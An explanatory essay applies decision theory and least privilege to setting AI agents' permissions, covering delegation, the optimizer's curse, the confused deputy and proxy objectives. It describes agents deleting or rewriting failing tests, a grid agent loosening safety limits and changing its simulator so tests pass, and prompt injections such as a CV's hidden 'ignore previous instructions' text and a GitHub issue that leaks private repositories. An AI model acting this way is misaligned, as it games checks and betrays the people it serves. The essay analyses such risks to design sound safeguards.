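# Decision theory for setting the permissions of AI agents

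## Choosing an action, and choosing the actions someone else may take

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, works out steps towards it and carries them out with tools. It may search files, send messages, run code or spend money, and most current agents use a large language model to choose the steps. The person who assigns the task also decides, often without much thought, which tools and accounts the agent may use. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to make that decision deliberately. The person picks a set of permitted actions, the agent picks one action from the set, and the person bears the consequences. Economists have studied such choices for more than forty years under the name of delegation. Computer scientists have worked on program permissions since the 1960s, mostly without reference to the economists' work.

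### One chooser

A decision problem consists of some available actions, some ways the world might turn out, and a chooser who has to act before knowing which of them is the case. Utility is a number that records how good an outcome is for someone. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability given that action, and summed:

E[u(a)] = Σ P(outcome | a) × u(outcome)

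*One-Off Decisions*, a chapter of an AI textbook, has a small example. A delivery robot must get to the mail room. On the short way it has a 20% chance of falling down the stairs. The long way cuts the chance to 1% but takes much more time. The robot can also wear pads, which make a fall less damaging, do nothing to prevent one, and add weight. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 100, the four plans come out like this:

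| Plan | Utility with a fall | Utility without a fall | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, no pads | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Short way, pads | 35 | 95 | 83 |
| Long way, no pads | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |
| Long way, pads | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |

The first figure in the last column is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100. A robot that maximises expected utility puts on the pads and takes the short way.

Suppose that the robot had started without pads. Its best plan would have been worth 80.6, and the offer of pads would have raised that to 83. If the pads had been so heavy that both padded plans came out worse, the robot would have left them behind and kept its 80.6. The offer could not have hurt it. The same goes for any two sets of actions A and B where B contains everything in A:

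max E[u(a)] over B ≥ max E[u(a)] over A

The proof is that the best action in A is also in B, so a chooser who has B can still take it, and will choose another only if it is at least as good.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who rank menus of options and consider each menu at least as good as any of its subsets. Kreps also allowed for people who strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. For example, a traveller who doesn't know whether tomorrow will call for a coat or a swimsuit has a reason to pack both.

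The result needs four assumptions, and all of them can fail. The first is that the chooser bears the consequences. The second is that the chooser weighs the options correctly. Some economic models describe people who don't, and *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) points to work in which a smaller menu helps by protecting the chooser from temptation or regret. The third is that looking through the options takes no time or effort. Experimenters test for choice overload, which *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes as a greater tendency to avoid or put off choosing when the menu is larger. The fourth is that nobody else reacts to the new option. For example, letting a shop assistant open the safe gives robbers a reason to threaten the assistant.

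### Choosing for an agent that will choose

Delegation drops the first assumption. The principal is the person or organisation that sets the permissions and bears the results. The agent, in this case an AI system, chooses actions on the principal's behalf. (Computer security uses the first word differently. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, which would make the AI agent a principal too. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count five layers of principals, from the human user down to the tool that carries out the operation.)

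All the actions that the agent is able to carry out make up its action set. The part that the principal lets it use is the permitted set, D, which economists call the delegation set. Let u be the principal's utility and v the agent's, as they are for Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. The agent takes the action in D with the highest expected v. Call that action a(D). What the principal gets is

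W(D) = E[u(a(D))]

and the principal's problem is to choose the D that makes W(D) as large as possible. The agent works out its expectation with its own beliefs, and the principal works out W with the principal's. So a(D) can disappoint the principal because the two have different aims, or because the agent is wrong about the facts.

Suppose the delivery robot has an owner, whose utility u is the one in the table, while the robot's v counts only damage to the robot. If the owner permits only the short way without pads, W is 80.6. If the owner also permits the short way with pads, the robot puts them on and W rises to 83. If the owner then permits the long way too, the robot takes it in pads, its safest plan, and W drops to 74.55. Permitting those two extra plans loses the owner 8.45, although the plan worth 83 is still permitted. Each permitted set contains the one before it, yet W rises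 and then falls. Extra options could never cause such a fall for someone choosing their own action, but they can for a principal whose agent has different aims, makes mistakes or is steered by an outsider.

The definition of W is incomplete when two actions tie for the agent. For example, a robot whose v counted only the chance of a fall would be indifferent between pads and no pads on the short way. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of two schools of research on how to set rules for others, gives two ways to handle ties. Under the "benevolence hypothesis", the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so permitting both short plans gives a W of 83. Under "guaranteed efficiency", the principal assumes the agent will take the tied action that is worst for the principal, and W is 80.6. Benevolence is the default in the Russian school that Novikov belongs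 to. For an AI agent, guaranteed efficiency looks safer, at least until somebody has checked how the agent breaks ties, because nothing in v gives it a reason to break them in the principal's favour.

Permitting only the plan worth 83 works here because the robot's owner knows everything the robot knows. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) sets out a version of the problem, due to the economist Bengt Holmström, in which the principal fixes the set of permitted actions and only the agent observes the state of the world.

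An example from Herrmann and colleagues shows the value of a larger set in that case. The principal gives an event a probability of 0.5. One bet pays 1 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse, so either bet alone has an expected value of 0. The agent shares the principal's values but has better information. It gives the event a probability of 0.8 when the event is going to happen and 0.1 when it isn't. If the principal permits both bets, the agent always picks the winning one, so W is 1, compared with 0 if only one bet is permitted. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) describes a general tradeoff in which restrictions limit the agent's ability to choose against the principal but also make the decision less responsive to circumstances.

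All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the assumption rarely holds in practice, and that systems built on neural networks may have preferences that are circular or change with context. They defend it as a benchmark. The definition of W still applies when the assumption fails, because it requires only some prediction of what the agent will pick from D. Without a stable v, however, there is no easy way to make that prediction.

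### Least privilege

Computer scientists arrived at a rule about D in a different way. In February 1973 Jerome Saltzer, who worked on the security of an early multi-user system called Multics, circulated a two-page memo, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973). He wrote that a program should get the least privilege it needs to do its job, and that a designer should prevent even potential connections between programs unless they are necessary. Saltzer credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The next year he published five design principles drawn from Multics in an article. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer and Michael Schroeder expanded that article in 1975 into the tutorial that most people now cite.

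One of the eight principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial is least privilege, under which every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). Saltzer and Schroeder gave practical reasons for this rule, which apply even if the program has no aims of its own. The rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs, so improper uses are less likely, and there are fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse.

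Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, applies to writing down D. Saltzer and Schroeder advised listing what a program may do and refusing the rest, instead of listing what it may not do. Both kinds of list will contain mistakes, but those in a list of permissions are easier to notice because they tend to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

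The principal's problem is closely related to least privilege, the security rule of granting the smallest D that still gets the job done. But the solution to the principal's problem is the D with the highest W(D), whatever its size. In the example of the two bets, a principal who thought of the job as "place a bet" could satisfy least privilege by permitting only one of them, and would forgo the whole gain. Both approaches lead to the same D when the job is fixed and the principal knows which actions it requires.

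That condition was easier to meet in 1973. Saltzer had found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with what the system was for, and he attributed most violations to short-term programming convenience. Multics components, such as the traffic controller, each had a known job, whereas a general-purpose agent may get a different job every hour and discover halfway through that it needs something else. For agents, the rule now limits access to the minimum for the current task and context, so the limit changes with the task. Wider access requires explicit authorisation and is not inherited from the permissions the agent had at deployment. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both recommend least privilege for agents, though as guidance and not yet as enforceable regulation.

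Long before AI agents, people often claimed to follow the rule without doing so. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts and other identities used 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite a count of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed.

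### What the agent can do, may do and wants to do

An agent's action depends on three separate things: its abilities, its permissions and its utility v. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) models all three together. Actions lie on a line from low to high, and the principal sets a cap, the highest action allowed, such as a spending limit. The agent then takes the lowest of its preferred action, the highest action it is able to take, and the cap.

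Suppose an agent wants to spend $800 on advertising, its payment account holds $500, and its spending cap is $300. It spends $300. If the cap is raised to $700, it spends $500, because the account balance now limits it and the cap has no effect. A principal who watches the bills might wrongly conclude that $700 is a comfortable limit. If someone then tops up the account to $1,000, the agent spends $700 under the same cap. An agent's record of good behaviour may mean only that it couldn't do more at the time.

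An agent's instructions are distinct from its permissions. A language model that an operator has told to act as a research analyst may still be able to draw up a trading order and ask for its execution. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives this example and treats role prompts as useful steering that does not by itself create an enforceable boundary. Having a tool also does not amount to permission to use it. Surapani and colleagues make a related distinction between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a particular request, and a system that checks only the token will not stop that request.

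Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as one operation on one resource, such as writing to a given repository (a project's store of code). An agent's effective authority is the set of operations on resources that it can cause, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. The set D that the principal has in mind may be much smaller.

### A coding assistant with one task

Parkinson and colleagues use a running example that has all of these parts. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The user asks it to summarise the open issues (unresolved bug reports and requests) in one repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository. But the user has logged it in with a broad access token that covers all the repositories open to that user. The assistant also has some 40 tools,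 including 16 that can make changes.

The task needs two permissions, if each operation on each resource counts as one. A user with access to 25 repositories has given the assistant about 1,000, assuming that every tool works on every repository. The request for a summary does not reduce that number, because it specifies the assistant's task without changing what the token allows.

For this task, the surplus cannot raise W if the two tools are enough for the best summary and the assistant produces it. W is then as high as any permitted set could make it, so a larger D can only leave W unchanged or lower it. But an issue may point to a discussion in another repository, and an assistant limited to the two tools would then write a less complete summary. Choosing two tools therefore requires a judgement about what the job involves.

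The surplus can make W lower. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an attack on this kind of setup, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token with read access to only the one repository would have prevented this.

The narrower token would also be useless an hour later, when the user's next task is to fix a failing build and the assistant has to write code. The task after that may involve a different repository. The user can issue a new token each time, approve each extension by hand or, as Parkinson and colleagues propose, put a price on extra authority. The user can also keep the broad token, but then the assistant has write access to every repository while it reads a list of bug reports.

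## Why more options can leave the principal worse off

The coding assistant with the broad token had about 1,000 permissions for a task that needed two. Extra permissions can lower W in four ways. The agent may have different goals from the principal, it may misjudge how good an option is, an outsider may take control of it, or other people may change their behaviour because of what it can do. It helps to know which is the main danger, because the remedies differ. For example, an agent that shares all the principal's goals can still obey an instruction a stranger planted in a file.

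### Different goals

Suppose the agent must next deal with some failing tests, which are small programs that check whether the main code works. It can report the cause, patch the code, or delete the tests so that nothing fails. The principal wants working code, but the agent's objective is mostly to get rid of the failures with little effort.

| Action | Principal's utility, u | Agent's utility, v |
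|---|---|---|
| Report the cause | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the code | 3 | 2 |
| Delete the failing tests | −20 | 4 |

If the principal permits all three actions, the agent deletes the tests and W is −20. If the principal permits only reports and patches, the agent writes a patch and W is 3. If the principal permits only reports, W is 1. The middle-sized set is the best of the three. Permitting only patches would also give 3, as long as the agent could always find a patch. If it fails to find one one time in five and then does nothing, which is worth 0, W is 2.4 with patches alone and 2.6 with reports permitted as well.

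Both parties prefer a patch to a report, so a principal who had only ever permitted those two actions would never have seen a disagreement. The size of the loss also depends little on how strongly the agent prefers deletion. Deletion has a v of 4 in the table, but the agent would still have chosen it at 2.1, while at 1.9 it would have written the patch. An agent whose preferences are almost right can therefore do as much damage as one whose preferences are far off, if the permitted set contains the wrong action.

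Deleting the tests is easy to forbid once somebody thinks of it, but the agent could also skip them or rewrite them so that they always pass. A list of prohibitions has to cover all of these actions, while Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of listing what is allowed forbids them by default. The list of allowed actions still has to be specific, since permission to "edit files" covers both patching the code and rewriting the tests. When the disagreement is simpler, such as an agent always wanting to spend $100 more than its principal would, economists can calculate the best cap. Other researchers have proved results about very capable agents with a wrong objective. Such agents may find harmful actions that nobody listed.

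### Estimation error

An agent with exactly the principal's goals can still choose badly if it works from estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because its value was overestimated, and picking the highest estimate favours both.

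If three options are all truly worth 0, and each is estimated with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. A chooser who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

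The disappointment does no harm here, because every option is worth 0. It matters when the true values differ. In the simulation in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in its simulation. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

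A principal adding permissions should worry most about adding many bad options. Suppose the agent has one option that is surely worth 1, and the principal adds n options that are each truly worth −1. The agent knows the value of the sure option but has to estimate the others, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A bad option looks better than the sure one if its error is greater than 2, which has a probability of about 0.023. The chance that at least one of them does so is

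P = 1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

and W is 1 − 2P, because choosing a bad option costs the principal 2.

| Bad options added | Chance that the agent picks one | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

Each added option here raises the chance of a mistake by about 2 percentage points, so none looks dangerous on its own. The agent's estimates are unbiased throughout.

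There is a good reply to this argument, which is that the agent in the table is naive. Smith and Winkler proposed that the chooser should combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a view of what such options are usually worth. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 blog post, gives their formula:

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

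If the errors are large compared with the real differences between options, α is close to 0 and the chooser mostly ignores the estimate. In the example, all the added options are worth −1, so their true values have no spread and α is 0. A chooser who knew this would revise every added option's estimate to −1 and always take the sure option. W would stay at 1 for any n, so extra options would again be harmless.

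Even an imperfect discount helps. Suppose the chooser wrongly believes that the added options vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Then α is 0.5, a bad option is chosen only if its estimate is above 3, and the chance of a mistake with 100 bad options is only 0.3%. If the chooser also puts the average at 0 instead of −1, the chance rises to 13% and W is 0.75, which is worse than with no extra options but much better than −0.80.

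titotal ran a simulation that is useful for thinking about restrictions, though the subject was charity. It had 30 projects whose true effects came from the same distribution. For half of them the estimates had errors four times as large as for the rest. A naive chooser picked one of the poorly measured projects 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the poorly measured projects altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. Discounting did better still, because it kept all 30 projects available and demanded a much higher estimate from the uncertain ones. So a principal can partly make up for an agent's naivety by withholding the options that it is worst at judging, though a well-calibrated agent would do better with the full set.

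It is hard to know how much to discount estimates, because nobody observes the true values and so nobody can measure how widely they vary. titotal also warns that a correction introduces new errors. Estimates for related options may share errors, which weakens the optimizer's curse, and in that case a correction that assumes independent errors would be too large. A principal whose agent does the same job thousands of times is in a better position than a charity evaluator, because the principal can check the agent's forecasts against results.

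Language models seldom write down an estimate for every option, so we need experiments to find out whether having more options worsens their choices. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which AI assistants ordered meals from restaurants run by AI agents. They measured consumer welfare, the value of the meals that met customers' needs minus the prices paid. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4.

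Bansal and colleagues suggest that the assistants were too ready to accept early offers, which were more likely to be poor when the list was longer. The optimiser's curse was probably not the cause, because most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues add that the effect may come partly from the design of their market. The models are also more than a year old.

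Agents can perform better when they have fewer tools to choose from. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes a method that cut a set of 15 tools to between three and seven for each type of task. Accuracy rose on all eight models tested, and on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it rose from 0.565 to 0.815. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, compared lists of five tools with shorter lists whose length depended on the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time from the lists of five and 93.1% from the shorter ones. However, short lists can leave out the right tool. In a test with tools from a much larger collection, the lists that varied in length included it for 61.9% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the lists of five.

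Stronger models may not need a shorter menu. In *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis with 100 tools, large models did better with all 100 than with only the tools that a verified solution used. Smaller models did better with the reduced set. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that showing every tool, instead of those chosen for the task, changed the success rate by −2.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.0 to 0.5, which is compatible with no effect. The longer menu also raised the cost by adding about 17,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

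The tool experiments measure how easily a model gets confused, but provide little evidence about what happens when one of the extra tools can do serious damage. They also changed which tools the model saw, rather than which tools it was permitted to use. The agent's credentials may still allow the agent to use a tool that isn't listed, so shortening the list can reduce mistakes without taking any authority away from someone who hijacks the agent.

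### Hijacking

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the directory that held the statistics and the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the debugging file, and the compiler wrote over the bills.

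The compiler had no goals and made no estimates. Hardy says the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it but "became wrong" when the compiler received the extra permission. The company gave the compiler authority to write statistics, and the user gave it authority to write debugging output. The compiler had no way to keep the two authorities separate, so it used the company's authority to carry out the user's request.

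Tymshare's engineers could have made the compiler reject the billing file as an output file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some requests to write to it might be legitimate. They added a command for switching between the two kinds of authority, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a system of capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

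AI agents have a worse version of this problem, because they take in instructions and information as a single stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The system may follow the hidden text even though the applicant has no access to the system.

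Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by making the database treat user input strictly as data. David C argues that this may never be possible for language models, which have no internal boundary between instructions and data. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to resist injected instructions or by marking outside text as untrusted. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will still succeed, and to limit what the system can do when they do.

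We can put this assumption into the formula for W. Let q be the probability that an attacker takes control, and let W₀(D) be what the principal gets if nobody does. If the attacker then picks the permitted action that is worst for the principal,

W(D) = (1 − q) × W₀(D) + q × (lowest u in D)

For the agent that may report or patch, W is 2.998 if q is 1 in 1,000. If the principal also permits it to publish files, W drops to 1.997. The agent would never publish files by itself, but the permission would let an attacker use it to expose the company's passwords, a loss of 1,000. The added permission therefore reduces the agent's value to the principal by about a third.

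The formula is pessimistic, since most attackers want money or data and don't care whether their action is the worst one for the principal. But it shows why least privilege is most useful against hijacking. Adding a permission can reduce the lowest u in D but never raise it. The principal has to weigh that possible loss against any increase in W₀.

David C also passes on a rule from a social media discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant in the GitHub attack would have lost access to its user's private repositories as soon as it opened an issue written by a stranger. But it then could not have used private code to find the cause of the bug the stranger reported.

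### Other people's reactions

An option can hurt the principal even if the agent never takes it, if someone else knows that the agent could. Suppose an agent is buying a software licence that is worth $100 to its principal and costs the seller $60 to provide. The seller will name one final price. If the seller knows that the agent may pay up to $100, the price will be about $100 and the principal will gain almost nothing. If the seller knows that the agent may pay only up to $70, the best price the seller can get is $70, and the principal gains $30.

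The economist Thomas Schelling made famous the argument that a negotiator who can't offer more can sometimes get better terms. The cap has to be low enough to affect the price and high enough to leave the seller a profit. If the licence cost the seller $80 to provide, a cap of $70 would prevent a sale that an agent without the cap might have negotiated at $90. The seller also has to believe that the agent can't exceed the cap. An agent that can ask its principal for more money isn't really bound by the cap, so a cap that helps in a negotiation may conflict with a rule that lets the agent ask for exceptions.

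*When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026) argues that limits help in many other dealings. People find it easier to trust someone who can't break a promise or hide what they are thinking. Grace suggests that an extremely capable AI system might be a less attractive accountant than a human, if you can trust only the human to be unable to hack your accounts. All these cases involve other people, and Grace knows of no situation in which being less capable would help a creature alone in the universe.

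Grace's argument is about ability, and it applies to permissions only if other people can check them. A hospital might let a company's agent read some of its records if the agent could not send messages outside the hospital. The hospital would have less reason to allow this if the company could restore the agent's permission to send messages the next day without telling anyone.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

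Herrmann and colleagues combine several of these considerations in one model. They describe an agent by its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how close v is to u) and its reach (the decision problems and options it has access to). A principal is usually uncertain about all three.

One of their examples shows how better information can fail to make up for different goals. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Whoever is in charge can open it, in which case the principal gets the contents, or leave it shut, in which case the principal gets 0. The contents are worth 2 on average, so a principal acting alone opens the box and has a W of 2. The agent has an advantage, because before it decides it learns one of the values that are not in the box. If it shares the principal's goals, W rises to 2.33. But suppose the agent gets either 4 more than the principal from opening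 the box or 3 less, with equal probability. It now opens the box sometimes when it shouldn't and leaves it shut sometimes when it should open it. W falls to 1.92, slightly worse than if the principal had done the job alone. (These values of W follow from the set-up; the paper itself uses a different measure.)

The model can also represent hijacking, because it allows the principal to be uncertain about what the agent wants, and a hijacked agent is one whose v is the attacker's. It can include other people's reactions through reach. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a capable agent may create situations its principal would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

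### Trusting an agent with every problem

Herrmann and colleagues say that a principal "values" an agent if, in every decision problem, the principal expects at least as much utility from letting the agent choose as from any particular available action.

Dorst and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the principal and the agent have the same goals, this comes down to a condition on beliefs called total trust. For example, if the principal learns that the agent expects next year's profit from a project to be at least $1 million, the principal must then expect at least $1 million too. The same must hold for every quantity and every threshold.

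Herrmann and colleagues extend the analysis to agents with different goals and show that a principal willing to delegate every problem to an agent must be almost perfectly aligned with it. Their theorem concerns what the principal would prefer after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. The principal values the agent if and only if the agent shares every strict preference between two actions that the principal would then have. The two must therefore also nearly agree about probabilities. If the agent thinks one event is more likely than another, the informed principal must think it at least as likely as the other.

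The proof constructs a decision problem from a single disagreement. Suppose that for some combination of beliefs and goals the agent might have, the informed principal would prefer to patch the code and the agent would prefer to delete the tests. The decision problem has two actions. If the agent has that combination, the first action patches the code and the second deletes the tests. Otherwise, both actions have the same result. An agent with that combination will choose the second action, and in every other case the choice makes no difference. So the principal expects to lose by delegating this problem, and therefore does not value the agent.

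The construction's most important technical assumption is richness, which means that any two actions can be combined into a third that matches the first if an event happens and the second if it doesn't. The construction also assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and goals, and that the principal can't rely on the agent to break ties helpfully.

The theorem is strict because it covers every decision problem. A principal who will face only some kinds of problem can tolerate much more disagreement with the agent. For example, a principal might think there is a 50% chance of rain and have to accept or refuse a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The agent is badly underconfident: it puts the chance at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. Letting the agent decide is still at least as good as deciding alone, whatever x is. If x is 0.5, the agent bets only when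 it is going to rain. The two would still disagree about some bets. If x is 0.9, a principal who knew that the agent's estimate was 60% would infer that rain was certain and take the bet, but the agent refuses it.

The theorem rules out handing every possible decision to an agent, which no principal would do anyway if the agent had a narrow job.

The objection is weaker for a general-purpose agent with broad access, because the problems it faces depend on what its users ask and what it reads. An attacker who can plant text where the agent will read it has some control over those problems, and will look for ones where the agent chooses badly.

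### Scoring an agent on the problems it will meet

For narrower delegation, Herrmann and colleagues adapt a scoring rule. Each problem is a gamble that the chooser can accept or refuse, and refusing gives the principal 0. The loss, L, is the average cost of mistakes, which include both accepting a gamble that loses and refusing one that would have won. The gain, G, is the average winnings from gambles accepted correctly. The score is

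S = L − G

so a lower score is better. The principal works out one score for acting alone, using the problems that the principal would face, and another for the agent, using the problems that the agent would face. Delegation is worthwhile if the agent's score is no higher.

Their example of reach has five boxes. The principal and the agent have the same goals and beliefs, and both open a box if its contents are worth at least 0 on average. Only the agent can reach the last two boxes.

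| Box | Possible contents | Decision | Loss | Gain | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | Open | 2.00 | 4.00 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | Open | 4.00 | 4.00 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | Leave shut | 1.67 | 0 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Open | 0 | 2.50 | Agent only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | Open | 0 | 5.00 | Agent only |

In box 1, for example, the only bad result is −6, which comes up a third of the time, so the loss is 2. The two good results are 3 and 9, so the gain is (3 + 9) / 3 = 4. Each chooser is equally likely to face any box within its reach. For the principal alone, the average loss is 2.56 and the average gain is 2.67, giving a score of −0.11. For the agent, the average loss is 1.53 and the average gain is 3.10, giving a score of −1.57. The principal should therefore delegate, even though the agent is no wiser or better informed.

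Enough reach can make up for an agent's bad intentions. Herrmann and colleagues note that if the agent's worst option is better for the principal than anything the principal could do alone, the principal should delegate even to an agent that is trying to minimise the principal's payoff. They also note that more reach can leave the principal much worse off if it adds worse options, but they don't work out an example.

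The following extension is not in the paper. Suppose the agent also has access to a sixth box, which always gives the principal a loss of 20, and opens it because of a difference in goals, a mistake or an injected instruction. The average loss rises to 4.61, the average gain falls to 2.58, and the score becomes about +2.03, so the principal would do better alone. If the principal withholds the sixth box, the score returns to −1.57 and delegation is worthwhile again. The principal can therefore restrict the agent's access instead of choosing between full access and no agent.

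This assumes that an agent denied the box never comes across it. If the agent still spends one turn in six in front of a box it may not open, the score is −1.31, which is a little worse than −1.57 because those turns are wasted, but still far better than acting alone.

The effect of adding the bad sixth box also depends on how often it turns up. The principal's expected utility is 1.90 from delegating the five original boxes and 0.67 from acting alone. If those five remain equally likely, delegating with full access is better than acting alone until the bad box makes up about 5.6% of the agent's problems, or one in 18. Withholding the bad box is better than allowing it at any frequency, because it never benefits the principal.

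The score and W can favor different choices because the score counts a missed win as a loss, while the principal's utility from a refused gamble is 0. Suppose the sixth box costs 6 instead of 20 and is as common as the others. The agent's score is then −0.31, which is better than the principal's −0.11, so under the rule the principal should delegate. But W is 0.58 with the agent and 0.67 without it. A principal who cares about expected utility should go by W and keep the job, or withhold the box and delegate.

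## Limiting how hard an agent pursues an imperfect objective

If it is impractical to split a broad permission, such as permission to edit files, into narrower ones, the principal could instead keep the permission and limit how hard the agent tries to increase v. This can help if v is a reasonably good guide to u for ordinary actions and is inaccurate mainly for a few unusual actions that score very highly.

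### Objectives that leave something out

Researchers call v a proxy when a designer wrote it, or trained it on data, to stand in for u. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) formalised this for AI agents. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarises their result as showing that maximising v can be arbitrarily bad for u when resources are limited and v covers only some of the features the principal cares about.

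For example, suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between making a program fast and making it secure. Let u be ln(hours on speed) + ln(hours on security), and let v be ln(hours on speed) alone. With five hours on each, u is 3.2 and v is 1.6. If the agent spends 9.99 hours on speed, v rises to 2.3 and u falls to −2.3. As the time left for security approaches zero, u falls without limit.

Optimising for an imperfect objective usually does its damage late. Gao and colleagues built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that were very similar on a model's original outputs, then optimised for the proxy. By Cohen and colleagues' account, the real reward followed a roughly quadratic curve, rising at first and later falling. A principal who stopped early would therefore have gained from using the proxy.

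### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward u a designer would have to put into a proxy v before an agent could safely optimise v as hard as possible. Both u and v score every outcome regardless of how the agent brought it about, and u takes values between −1 and 1. The designer fixes v in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected v. Because the agent optimises v without error, any harm comes from differences between v and u.

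One of the two reference points used to define catastrophe is the contemporary value, the best W that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about either the environment or u. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. It is useless but harmless, so the principal keeps roughly what they had before.

The other reference point is the primordial value. This is the best W that an agent can produce when it knows the environment and optimises fully, but its objective contains no information about u. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something nobody would want. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to 0 and the contemporary value to be much higher. They set a safety threshold between the two and count any W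 below it as catastrophic.

One example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its objective, v, rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a large blackout, whereas doing nothing would have left the grid as it was. The designer could add a penalty for changing the simulator, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

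Theorem 1 gives the least information that v must contain about u if W is to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/r) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − r))]

Here t is the safety threshold, and r is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the outcomes it is based on. The attainability p measures how reliably a capable agent could bring about one specific outcome if it tried. Each outcome has an average reliability over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

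With t = 0.5, r = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the part in square brackets is 2.33, so v needs at least 2.33 million bits.

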